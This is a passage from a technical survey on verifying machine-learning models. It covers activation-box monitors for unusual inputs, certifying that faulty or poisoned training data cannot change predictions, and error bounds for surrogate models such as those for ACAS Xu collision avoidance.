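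They also need to compare each example's activations with the boxes for its recorded label. When the worn bearing labelled "healthy" is held out, the network will probably predict "worn", and the activations may fall inside a "worn" box, in which case step 5 would accept the example. Comparing (6, 7) with the "healthy" boxes reveals the conflict. As with other held-out checks, this one can still miss a mistake that recurs throughout the data.

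Held-out checks also produce false alarms, and a short calculation shows how many to expect. Suppose one box covers d neurons and n examples, and a new, normal example is exchangeable with those n, as in the conformal tests. For any one neuron, the new value is the lowest of all n + 1 with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), and the same goes for the highest. The chance that at least one neuron leaves its range is therefore at most

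2d / (n + 1).

With 40 neurons and 1,000 examples, this is about 8 percent. With 100 examples it is 79 percent, though the actual rate is about 55 percent if the neurons vary independently. Splitting a class into many clusters makes the boxes tighter but can raise the false alarm rate, because fewer examples set each range. The calculation also assumes that the network was not trained on any of these examples. If it was trained on the ones that set the ranges, their activations may be more alike than those of new examples, which would make false alarms more common.

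Engineers can reduce the number of flagged examples by enlarging every box, but they may then miss more outliers. As in the earlier searches, a flagged example may be a rare valid case.

### Boxes that allow for small input changes

A slight change in lighting or sensor noise can push a normal example just outside a box. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) prevents this by expanding the box to include every activation that a training example could produce if each input value changed by up to Δ. Cheng calculates these ranges with interval arithmetic, as some proof tools do. If such changes can move each activation in the bearing example by at most 0.2, the box becomes [0.8, 2.2] × [1.8, 3.2], and a new example at (2.1, 2.9) no longer causes an alarm.

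Under this guarantee, an alarm proves that no training example is within Δ of the input in every value. In a held-out check, an alarm therefore shows a gap in the other nine parts of the data, at least at the scale of Δ.

This does not limit the overall false-alarm rate, because many normal inputs may lie further than Δ from every training example. It also does not guarantee that the method detects any outliers. The calculated ranges are over-approximations, so the boxes may be larger than necessary and miss more outliers. The guarantee also covers inputs close to a faulty training example, so these will pass too. Cheng's proof is for a single monitor built from the whole training set. With separate boxes for each class, a small change to an input could alter the predicted class, so the input would be checked against the wrong boxes, unless the engineers also prove local stability.

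Cheng tried the method on a small laboratory race track with a network that plans a path from camera images. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice stayed roughly the same. At 30 images a second, this would still mean a false alarm about every 27 seconds on average. Some other monitors in the trial raised no false alarms but gave few warnings about real problems.

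### The original box experiments

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some classes in each of four image datasets and treated the remaining classes as outliers. They compared boxes against on/off patterns and against a simple rule that flags an image when the network's highest class probability is low. The rule did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because networks often assign a high probability to some class even when the image is an outlier.

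The paper shows detection and false-alarm rates as bar charts without printing the numbers. Boxes worked well on the whole, but the traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill the boxes. For that data, the researchers used fewer clusters and enlarged each box by 10 percent. In one version of the experiment, they added test images of the known classes to the boxes. This necessarily removed every false alarm, because they then checked the same images. More informatively, it often barely reduced the detection of unknown classes.

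Boxes are also faster to check, taking about 2 seconds for 10,000 digits with four layers, compared with 17 seconds for on/off patterns on one layer. The pattern method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, although engineers can avoid this by monitoring only the most important neurons.

A later comparison by Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) was much less favourable to boxes. Their paper, *Monitizer*, presents a tool that tunes and compares detectors. They tuned four detectors to recognise photographs as outliers for a network trained on digits, while accepting at least 70 percent of normal digits.

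| Detector | Normal digits flagged | Photographs flagged | Clothing flagged | Japanese characters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 51% | 31% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 14% | 15% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 91% | 91% |

The boxes flagged normal digits more often than any of these outliers, so random flags would have worked better. But the settings came from a random search, and when Azeem and colleagues tuned the detectors to recognise Japanese characters instead, boxes did better than the other three on most kinds of noisy or distorted digits. The box program ran out of memory on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the method only needs to store two numbers per neuron for each box.

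Results can even depend on the hardware. Two detectors used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from the average relative to their usual spread. They separated photographs from digits perfectly on a graphics processor (AUC 1.00), but their AUC was only about 0.47 on an ordinary processor. The activations differed by at most about a millionth between the two processors, but a standard statistical function amplified this into a large difference in the detectors' scores.

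### Newer comparisons

A box that only accepts or rejects examples cannot rank them, so it has no AUC. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore score an example by how many of its values fall outside the nearest box, or by the total distance of those values from the box. With the original bearing box, the count is 1 for (4, 2.5) and 2 for (6, 7), and the distances are 2 and 8. When the network is unsure of the class, they average the scores for all classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

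The table gives AUCs for the weighted count and four other detectors. "Far" outliers are very different images, such as textures, and "near" outliers are similar images from unknown classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded boxes | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.786 |
| SCALE, which rescales activations | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.965 | 0.814 |
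| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| Highest class probability | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.743 | 0.554 |

Graded boxes are competitive with newer methods, but no detector is best in every case. For near outliers on CIFAR-100, using the highest class probability gave 0.803, slightly better than the weighted box count's 0.800.

Outliers inside a real dataset can be much harder to find. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested 21 detectors, none of which used boxes, with each of eight classifiers. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, the best combination accepted 64.4 percent of the outliers. Among the validation set's 48,365 normal images and these 655 outliers, it would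 flag about 2,400 normal images and 233 outliers, so about 9 percent of the flags would be correct.

Human reviewers also struggle with such images. The researchers started with 2,597 images that an earlier review had failed to assign to any class. They found that 962 did belong to an ImageNet class and could not decide whether another 980 did.

Detectors may do even worse on networks that estimate a number, like the bearing estimator. *MOOD* (2026) tested networks that predict properties of materials, and the best detector that needed no labelled outliers had an average AUC of 0.531, barely better than guessing. AUCs in individual settings varied widely, and some were close to 1.

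Reported gains from combining detectors can be misleading, because researchers often fit the combination to some images from an outlier dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that the gains disappeared when the whole outlier dataset was excluded from fitting. An engineer who tunes a detector on one kind of sensor fault should therefore test it on a different kind.

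### Limits on what any detector can learn

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) ask whether any method can learn to detect outliers when its training data come only from known classes and later data may also come from unknown ones. They use "probably approximately correct" learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best detector available. They derive a condition that every learnable problem must meet, then use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

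A simple example shows why detecting outliers is difficult. Suppose the possible inputs are divided into two million cells. Normal data fall evenly into one million of them, outliers fall into the others, and a cell's position doesn't indicate which kind it contains. A training set of 1,000 normal examples covers at most 1,000 cells, and each remaining cell is almost equally likely to contain either kind. More data would help, but for any fixed number of examples, a detector would do little better than chance if there were enough cells.

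Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish "uniform" learning, where one number of examples must be enough for every problem considered, from "non-uniform" learning, where the number can depend on the problem. They show that several cases that are impossible under the uniform definition are possible under the non-uniform one. In the example, the training data would eventually cover all the normal cells, however many there are, but engineers who don't know how many there are cannot tell when they have enough data. Fang and colleagues also point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

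A detector that works with limited data must therefore rely on some assumption about normal data or outliers. Henzinger and colleagues assume that activations near the output are similar within a class and different between classes. This can fail because a network may discard the information that makes an example unusual. If the bearing network has learned to ignore temperature, a reading of −999 °C leaves its activations unchanged, so no activation test can detect it, but a simple range rule would.

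Knowing which outliers are likely can help more than a better score. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare an image with written names, including names of things outside ImageNet. With the best list that another AI model helped to write, one model still accepted 51 percent of the outliers. With the correct names of all 522 kinds of object in the outlier set, the same model accepted only 6 percent.

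## Can it be proved that faulty training data would not change a prediction?

None of these searches will find every faulty record, but a fault that stays in the training set may do no harm. If every dataset that could be the true one leads to the same prediction, engineers don't need to know which one is true. For some models and some kinds of fault, a tool can prove that the prediction would be the same. The field is young. In 2021, Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning dealt with networks that were already trained.

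A proof of this sort starts from a fault model, which states exactly how the recorded data may differ from the true data. Examples are "at most ten labels are wrong" and "any temperature may be off by up to 2 degrees". The fault model and the recorded data together define a set of possible datasets. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, state the goal as

for every D′ in T(D), the model M(D′) has property P.

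Here D is the recorded dataset, T(D) is the set of possible datasets, and M is the training procedure. For a classifier, P usually means that a particular input keeps its class. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction "certified stable", and "certified correct" if the class is also right. For the bearing estimator, P might mean that the estimate for one bearing moves by less than 50 hours.

### One doubtful label

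Suppose engineers fit the line y = wx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, y), and know only that the last label lies between 2 and 9. The slope is

w = (1·1 + 2·2 + 3·y) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = (5 + 3y)/14.

The slope rises steadily with y, so calculating it at y = 2 and y = 9 gives its minimum (0.79) and maximum (2.29) across infinitely many possible datasets.

If the prediction at x = 1 must stay below 2.5, it does so whatever the label is, and nobody needs to check the label. At x = 2, the prediction lies between 1.57 and 4.57. If the limit there is 4, any label above 7.67 would push the prediction over it, so somebody must check the label. Most of these methods certify predictions one at a time because the same doubtful record can matter for one prediction but not for another.

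This example is easy because a short formula gives the slope and only one label is in doubt. Usually there are too many possible datasets to try one by one, and most models have no formula for their weights. The tools therefore run the training procedure once on an abstraction that covers all the possible datasets.

### Training a decision tree on many datasets at once

A decision tree chooses its questions by counting labels, so a tool can replace each count with a range. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, built a tool called Antidote on this idea. Their fault model says that an attacker may have added up to n false records, so the true dataset is the recorded one minus at most n rows. For a given input, the tool works as follows:

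1. Describe all the possible datasets by the recorded rows and the number n.
2. For every question the tree could ask, calculate the best and worst score it could get. The score measures how mixed the labels are on each side of the split.
3. Keep every question that might have the best score.
4. Follow the input to its side of each remaining question, and keep only the rows on that side.
5. Repeat down to the chosen depth, then calculate the range of each class's share of the remaining rows.

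The tool certifies a prediction if the lowest possible share of one class exceeds the highest possible share of every other class. It never builds the whole tree, because only the path that the input takes can affect the prediction.

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black, and a decision tree with a single split. The best split separates numbers up to 10 from larger ones. Seven of the nine numbers up to 10 are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. If up to two of the 13 rows may be false, removing none, one or two of them gives 92 possible datasets. The same split remains a best choice for all of them. Among the numbers up to 10, the share of white ranges from 5/7, if two white rows are removed, to 1, if two black rows are removed. White is therefore the majority in every case, which certifies the prediction against up to two false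 rows.

The ranges become much looser when several questions remain possible. For example, if one of those nine rows may be false and the input is 4, the next question could be either "at most 3?" or "at most 4?". The first question puts the input with rows 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second puts it with rows 0 to 4. A single description of both cases must include all nine rows and allow five of them to be missing. Antidote can instead track the two cases separately, which is more precise but takes more time and memory.

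Drews and colleagues compared the two versions on 13,007 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, using trees of depth 3 and allowing for 64 false images. The version that keeps the cases apart certified 52 of 100 test digits, taking 32 seconds each on average. The version that merges them certified 15, taking 0.7 seconds each. The first version is more precise, but its average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. With greyscale images, which allow many more questions, the tool certified 38 of 100 digits at depth 2, in about 800 seconds each. Checking by retraining would have required more than 10¹⁷⁴ trees.

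### Missing records, wrong labels and faults in one group

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends the tool to cover missing records and wrong labels as well as false records. Users can write their own fault models by combining these faults and restricting each one to a group. For the bearings, a fault model might allow up to 20 wrong labels from supplier B and up to 50 missing records of cold running.

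Each block changes the ranges in its own way. Suppose an input ends up among 100 records, of which 60 say "worn" and 40 "healthy":

| Possible fault | Lowest share of "worn" | Highest share of "worn" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 false records | 52/92 = 57% | 60/92 = 65% |
| 8 missing records | 60/108 = 56% | 68/108 = 63% |
| 8 wrong labels | 52/100 = 52% | 68/100 = 68% |

Wrong labels do the most damage because each one removes a record from one class and adds it to the other. "Worn" keeps its majority with up to 19 false or 19 missing records, but with no more than nine wrong labels. The calculation for missing records doesn't depend on what their sensor readings would have been, so it covers infinitely many possible datasets.

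Meyer and colleagues tried the tool on three datasets about people, using trees of depth 2 for the income dataset and depth 1 for the other two. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that the tool certified.

| Labels that may be wrong | Drug use (1,262 training records) | Reoffending (4,629) | Income (32,561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 94.5 | 81.9 | 95.8 |
| 0.1% | 94.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
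| 0.2% | 94.5 | 47.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.4% | 92.1 | 20.6 | 34.8 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 3.0 | Out of memory |

Results were worst on the reoffending data, probably because no single question separates its classes well, so a few changed labels can change a prediction. Certifying one income prediction took 0.6 seconds with 0.1 percent of labels in doubt, but 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory with 0.6 percent. Certifying a prediction on the other datasets typically took less than a tenth of a second.

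Deeper trees are harder to certify, partly because all the faults could fall on one branch. If the first question splits the data in half, faults in 0.1 percent of all records could affect 0.2 percent of the records in either half. With 0.2 percent of the labels in doubt, the share of drug-use predictions that could be certified fell from 94.5 percent at depth 1 to 55.9 percent at depth 2 and 4.5 percent at depth 3.

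A prediction without a certificate may still be stable. On the reoffending data with 1 percent of labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues also changed labels at random and retrained the model 10,000 times. They found a changed prediction for 15 of 100 people. The tool had certified 3 percent of the test set, so roughly four in five predictions were neither certified nor shown to change.

The overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. With 0.4 percent of the reoffending labels in doubt, the tool certified 50.4 percent of predictions for White women and none for Black people. Engineers could calculate separate rates for light and heavy loads, or for high and low running temperatures, to see where the bearing data leave the least margin for error.

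### Linear models and relations between weights

For a model that outputs a number, the check uses a range of predictions instead of a majority, and the width of that range depends on how well the tool tracks relations between weights. Suppose the line in the earlier example also has an intercept. With the same three points, least squares gives a slope of (y − 1)/2 and an intercept of 2 − 2y/3. For y between 2 and 9, the slope lies in [0.5, 4] and the intercept in [−4, 0.67].

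Adding the slope and intercept intervals puts the prediction at x = 1 in [−3.5, 4.67]. But a higher label y raises the slope and lowers the intercept, so the two changes largely cancel. The prediction equals 1.5 − y/6, which lies in [0, 1.17], a range one seventh as wide.

*Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to keep such relations, as some proof tools do for finished networks. Here y = 5.5 + 3.5β, where the unknown β lies between −1 and 1. The slope is then 2.25 + 1.75β and the intercept is about −1.67 − 2.33β. Their sum is 0.58 − 0.58β, which gives the exact range. With several doubtful labels, each has its own unknown, whose coefficient shows how far that label can move the prediction. This helps engineers decide which labels to check first.

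The Zorro system handles ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Uncertain labels alone are easy to handle. If inputs are uncertain too, training multiplies unknowns together, and the formulas grow exponentially with the number of training steps. Zorro replaces these products with simpler terms that cover every value the products could take, and it limits the number of unknowns.

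In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, repeating such a simplified step produced ever larger zonotopes. They therefore designed the simplification to have a fixed point, a set of weights that another training step leaves unchanged. Zorro can calculate this set without running the steps, and the researchers prove that it contains the best weights for every possible dataset.

The experiments tested Zorro on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the medical charges of 1,338 insurance customers, using 80 percent of each dataset for training. A prediction counted as robust if the range of its possible values was narrower than 5 percent of the range of labels for the cars, or 0.8 percent for the charges. With larger label errors, an earlier interval method failed to certify most predictions, while Zorro still certified all of them. Zorro certified fewer when the cars' weights were uncertain instead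 of the labels. The experiments ran on an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the main results concern the width of the ranges, not running time.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the common practice of filling in each missing value from similar records. In one of their trials, the model trained on the filled-in data got the direction of an effect wrong. Zorro instead gives a range that covers every value the missing entries could have had.

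### Following a neural network through training

A neural network's final weights have no formula, so a tool has to follow the training procedure itself. Abstract gradient training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, keeps an interval for every weight. It extends earlier work in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Training proceeds in batches, and for each batch the tool does the following:

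1. Calculate a range for the network's output on each example, given the current weight intervals.
2. Work backwards through the network to get a range for each example's gradient, which is the change that the example asks of each weight.
3. Combine these ranges into a range for the average gradient, allowing for the worst faults in the fault model.
4. Update the weight intervals.

Suppose a batch has five examples whose gradients for one weight are 4, 3, 1, 0 and −2, with an average of 1.2. If one record may be false, the average without it could be as low as 0.5, if the 4 is removed, or as high as 2, if the −2 is removed. If an arbitrary record may have replaced a true one, the average could be any number, so training must clip every gradient to a fixed range. With a range of −5 to 5, the average lies between −0.6 and 2.6. After the first batch, each weight is an interval rather than a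 single number, so the gradients become intervals too.

At the end, the tool calculates the range of outputs for a new input over all the weights in the intervals. It certifies the prediction if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class. The whole procedure typically less than doubles the training time.

The guarantee holds only if the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings stay the same, so engineers who retrain with a new random seed need a new certificate. Preparing the data can also break the guarantee, because a faulty record may change an average or a scaling factor that affects every other record. In a test with handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues first compressed the images, which was safe only because their fault model allowed errors in the labels but not in the images.

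### Why the intervals widen

Weight intervals can grow at every step even when training itself settles down. The line through the origin shows this. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 repeats the update

w ← w − 0.05(14w − 5 − 3y).

The weight w appears twice. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it adds the width of the gradient term to the width of w. In reality a larger w also has a larger gradient, which pulls it back. Starting from w = 0, with y again between 2 and 9, the widths are:

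| Steps | True width of w | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 5.87 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 301 |

With a network, the bounds are looser for two more reasons. The tool assumes the worst faulty records for each weight separately, although the same records are unlikely to be the worst for every weight. It also allows n faults in every batch, even if the whole dataset has only n. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches, which dilute the faults, or fewer passes through the data. Larger networks and higher learning rates also loosened the bounds.

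#### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) avoids the double counting of w by treating each training step as one optimisation problem. The solver receives the possible data, the current weight intervals, the network, its gradients and the update as a single set of conditions. It finds the smallest and largest new value of every weight, so a network with 100 weights needs 200 solver runs per step. The conditions are "bilinear" because the network multiplies the weights by the data, and both are unknown. Yes-or-no variables represent the ReLU functions, as they do in exact proofs about finished networks.

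In the line example, this method treats both appearances of w as the same number, so the width settles at 1.5. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on 100 training points from two interleaved half-moons, with a network of about 100 weights. When each input value could be off by 0.01, the method certified correct predictions for 81.4 percent of test points, compared with 71.5 and 69.0 percent for two faster methods, including the 2024 version of abstract gradient training. With errors of 0.0001, all three methods certified between 83 and 84 percent.

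The more precise method is slower. Even with the smallest errors, one pass through the data took 19 seconds on average, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the other methods. In a separate timing test, enlarging the network from 27 weights to 152 increased the time for one pass from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds. On breast tumour data with 369 training records and 30 features, the certified share fell from 94 percent for errors of 0.001 to 51 percent for errors of 0.01.

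The method's flexibility may be more useful than its precision, because it accepts fault models that resemble real problems with data. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 older adults to predict how often people visit a doctor:

| What may be wrong with the training data | Predictions certified |
|---|---|
| Missing answers about mental health could have been any valid answer | 98.6% |
| Missing answers to any question could have been any valid answer | 95.8% |
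| People may have rated their mental health one level too high | 91.5% |

These percentages fit a test set of 71 people, so the missing answers about mental health left only one prediction uncertified. But the model was right for only 56.3 percent of people, so many of the certified predictions are wrong even though the missing answers could not change them.

#### Solving the whole training run

Even when each step is computed exactly, the bounds are somewhat loose, because between steps the tool stores only an interval for each weight and discards how the weights depend on each other and on the data. Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness on a small problem with 128 training points, a model with ten weights and one label that might be wrong. The table gives the combined width of the ten weight intervals.

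| Method | Combined width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact solution of each step separately | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact solution of the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from treating the whole run as one problem. To check the result, the researchers changed each of the 128 labels in turn and retrained the model. Every bound from the exact solution matched a weight that one of these changes produced. With so few possible datasets, retraining alone would have been enough. An exact solver is more useful when there are too many combinations to try, but the problem is then harder to solve. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) continues this line of work.

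### Larger networks

Interval methods are fast enough for larger networks, but the published trials simplify the task by training only the last layers. In one, Sosnin and colleagues used a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. It has two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and a layer of 100 units. They first trained it without images of one rare disease, then retrained the final layer with batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing that disease.

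The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch were in doubt, which is 20 percent of the new disease images. The method was less tolerant of errors in the images themselves. Changes of little more than 0.02 in the input values of about 500 images brought the guarantee below the original accuracy. Beyond that point, the method can no longer prove that adding the new images was worthwhile.

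Another trial used a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images, with four sizes of convolutional layer followed by layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The researchers retrained only these last layers, on video with difficult lighting, and allowed for errors in the recorded angles. The guaranteed accuracy depended strongly on how large each error could be.

In both trials, the fault model excludes the data that trained the earlier layers, so the certificate holds only with those layers fixed. The same would apply if an engineer adapted a network from another supplier.

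The best case for a network trained from scratch is a small network trained with large batches. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with a single layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use, in batches of 10,000 records. The bounds on the network's average prediction error stayed informative even when every record could be slightly wrong.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

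Engineers can avoid tracing the training procedure by splitting the data into separate parts, training one model on each and letting the models vote. A faulty record can affect only the model that trained on it. If that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. A lead of 60 votes to 30 therefore survives 14 changed records, which can reduce it to 46 to 44 at worst, but a fifteenth could produce a tie.

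This argument works for any size of fault and any kind of model, even one that has memorised its data. It requires that changing one record cannot move other records between parts. If the split depends on a record's contents, replacing a record may affect two models, because the old record leaves one part and the new one enters another.

An estimator can use the median in place of a vote. Suppose 91 models each estimate a bearing's remaining life. The median is the 46th smallest estimate, and each changed record can shift it by at most one place. With 14 changed records, it must stay between the 32nd and 60th smallest of the original estimates. If those are 2,900 and 3,050 hours, the median must stay between these two values.

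The drawback of voting is that each model sees little data. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method, abstract gradient training, with published results for Levine and Feizi's voting method, deep partition aggregation, on handwritten digits with wrong labels. The voting method used 3,000 models, so the 60,000 training images provided only 20 labels for each. Training the models took about 20 hours in total, while abstract gradient training produced its bounds in a few seconds. But voting gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. An aircraft would have to store and run all 3,000 models, unless the engineers used the vote only during design.

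The way engineers split the data determines which faults the vote can withstand. If a loose sensor spoils 500 records and a random split spreads them over all 91 parts, the fault could change every vote. If all the records from one sensor go into the same part, the fault can change only one vote, however many records it spoiled. But each model then learns from a single sensor and may do badly on readings from the others.

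### Choosing a fault model

A certificate for "at most ten wrong labels" covers every possible choice of up to ten records, so it doesn't show which records are wrong. A failed proof doesn't show this either, and the failure may only mean that the bounds are loose. Engineers still need the earlier searches, including influence estimates, to find faulty records.

A certificate also does not cover faults that the fault model leaves out. If one supplier entered minutes instead of hours in 5,000 records, a proof that allows for ten wrong labels does not show whether the prediction would change. Meyer and colleagues do not try to establish whether a fault model is right, and warn that proofs may mislead if users specify it badly. Some faults are also hard to express in a fault model, such as the absence of a whole operating condition that nobody thought of.

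Engineers should therefore base the number of faults on evidence. They could check a random sample of records against the original measurements. If they find no wrong labels in 300 records, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. In a dataset of 50,000 records, that still allows up to 500 wrong labels. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, or 50 labels, they would need to check about 3,000 records and find no errors.

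Most certificates for trees weaken badly before the error rate reaches 1 percent, and real datasets can have far higher error rates, as Larson and Leach found with scanned documents. Engineers with data like that would have to correct most of the labels before a certificate would be much use. They could also use a narrower fault model if they can show that the remaining errors are confined to one supplier, sensor or class.

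## When does a result proved on a surrogate hold for the original system?

A result carries over from a surrogate to the original if engineers know how far apart the two can be. Let f be the original and s the surrogate, and suppose they differ by at most d for every input in the domain. If s(x) ≥ c + d for every input x, then

f(x) ≥ s(x) − d ≥ c,

so the original never falls below c.

Suppose a pump must deliver at least 2.0 litres a minute, and engineers replace a slow simulation of it with a small network that is never off by more than 0.3. To prove that the pump meets the requirement, they must show that the network's output never falls below 2.3. If a proof tool finds a minimum of 2.4, the simulated flow is always at least 2.1, so the pump meets the requirement. A minimum of 2.2 is inconclusive, because the lowest simulated flow could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.5. A minimum of 1.6 shows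 that the pump fails the requirement, because the simulation gives at most 1.9 for the same input.

If the minimum lies between 1.7 and 2.3, engineers can run the simulation at the input where the network's output is lowest, which may produce a counterexample. If it doesn't, they need a smaller d, which they can get by training a more accurate surrogate or by dividing the domain into regions and finding a separate d for each.

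If a surrogate's output is never higher than the original's, any lower limit proved for the surrogate also holds for the original, with no added margin. Elboher and colleagues use the same idea for upper limits, with merged networks whose output is never lower than the original's.

### Where the error bound comes from

If the original is a table, a computer can compare it with the surrogate at every entry and find the largest difference. But the system may also use values between entries, and the rule for interpolating them is then part of the original. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that the wrong interpolation rule can cause collisions.

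A simulation has infinitely many possible inputs, so engineers need to know how much the difference between the simulation and the network can grow between the inputs they test. Suppose the pump simulation and the network each take a single number between 0 and 1, and neither output changes by more than 10 per unit of input. The engineers compare the two at 100 evenly spaced points, placed so that every input is within 0.005 of one, and find a largest difference of 0.2. Over a distance of 0.005, each output can change by at most 0.05. The difference is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3 everywhere.

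With five inputs, the same spacing takes 100⁵, or ten billion, simulations. The slope limit can also be hard to justify. Proof tools can bound a network's slope, but the limit for the simulation has to come from physics, because the simulation may be steepest between the samples.

If the original consists of known equations, a tool can sometimes prove the error bound directly. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train networks to imitate the equations of a moving system and certify a limit on the error. A proof about the motion must then allow for that error at every step, because each output becomes the next input. An error of 0.01 per step can add up to 0.2 after 20 steps. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10 percent, the total can reach 0.57.

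### Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

When none of these methods is practical, engineers can estimate d from a random sample. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) defines a probabilistic surrogate as one that differs from the original by at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε, over inputs drawn from a distribution that the engineers specify.

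Their originals are simulations of whole systems, such as a fighter aircraft with its autopilot. The inputs are starting conditions. The output is a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. If the aircraft must stay above the ground, for instance, the margin is its lowest altitude during the run. The method works as follows:

1. Draw n sets of starting conditions at random and simulate each one.
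2. Fit a surrogate that predicts the margin to half of the runs.
3. Sort the surrogate's errors on the other half from smallest to largest.
4. Let d be the error at position (n/2 + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. Label the region safe if the surrogate's lowest prediction is above d, and unsafe if its highest is below −d. Otherwise, divide the region and start again on each part.

With 100 runs and ε = 0.05, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so d is the 49th of 50 errors ranked from smallest to largest, or the second largest. A new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, as in the conformal outlier tests.

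#### What the probability refers to

The 95 percent is the chance that the error on one new random input is within d, averaged over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. An unlucky sample can give a d that covers fewer than 95 percent of inputs.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over inputs, not to any particular input. Suppose 4 percent of flights begin in icing conditions and the surrogate is badly wrong for all of them. The method can still meet its guarantee, although d covers none of these flights. If the aircraft then moves to a region where 20 percent of flights begin in icing, the guarantee no longer applies, because the inputs come from a different distribution. Fan and colleagues note that a guarantee for each input would be much stronger but hard to achieve without assumptions about the data.

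The chance that the method labels a region "safe" and the next run then fails is at most 5 percent. But if only half of all samples would lead to that label, up to 10 percent of runs could fail when the region is labeled safe.

#### Trials on simulated systems

Fan and colleagues tested the method with ε = 0.05. The table shows how much of the space of starting conditions received each label in four of the trials.

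| System and requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car settles near the centre of its lane | 77.2% | 22.0% | 0.8% |
| F-16 flies level without stalling | 67.2% | 32.8% | 0% |
| F-16 recovers from a dive before hitting the ground | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Artificial pancreas limits blood sugar over five meals | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the dive trial, the labels matched direct sampling of the simulation less closely than in the other trials. Fan and colleagues explain that the true results vary irregularly, which makes the method's labels conservative, and they suggest running more simulations per region. The method also labelled very small regions unsafe after finding a single failure in them.

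In the pancreas trial, by contrast, direct sampling found that 6.6 percent of the meal plans broke the limit, more than the 5 percent that the label allows. This is probably because the trial used only ten simulations per region. Five errors remain after the split, but the formula requires the sixth smallest, which does not exist. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 errors, or 38 simulations with an even split. Fan and colleagues' statement that the method can work with any number of samples is therefore true only if d may be infinite.

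A statistical bound can also be one-sided. Ducoffe (2022), in slides from Airbus, calls a surrogate safe at level 1 − ε if it overestimates the original with probability at least 1 − ε, and describes shifting the surrogate's output to achieve this. A one-sided bound suits a quantity such as braking distance, where only an underestimate is dangerous.

### A network in place of a collision-avoidance table

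ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an example of how engineers can use a surrogate that is sometimes wrong. Its table lists a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The scores depend on the distance, angle and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

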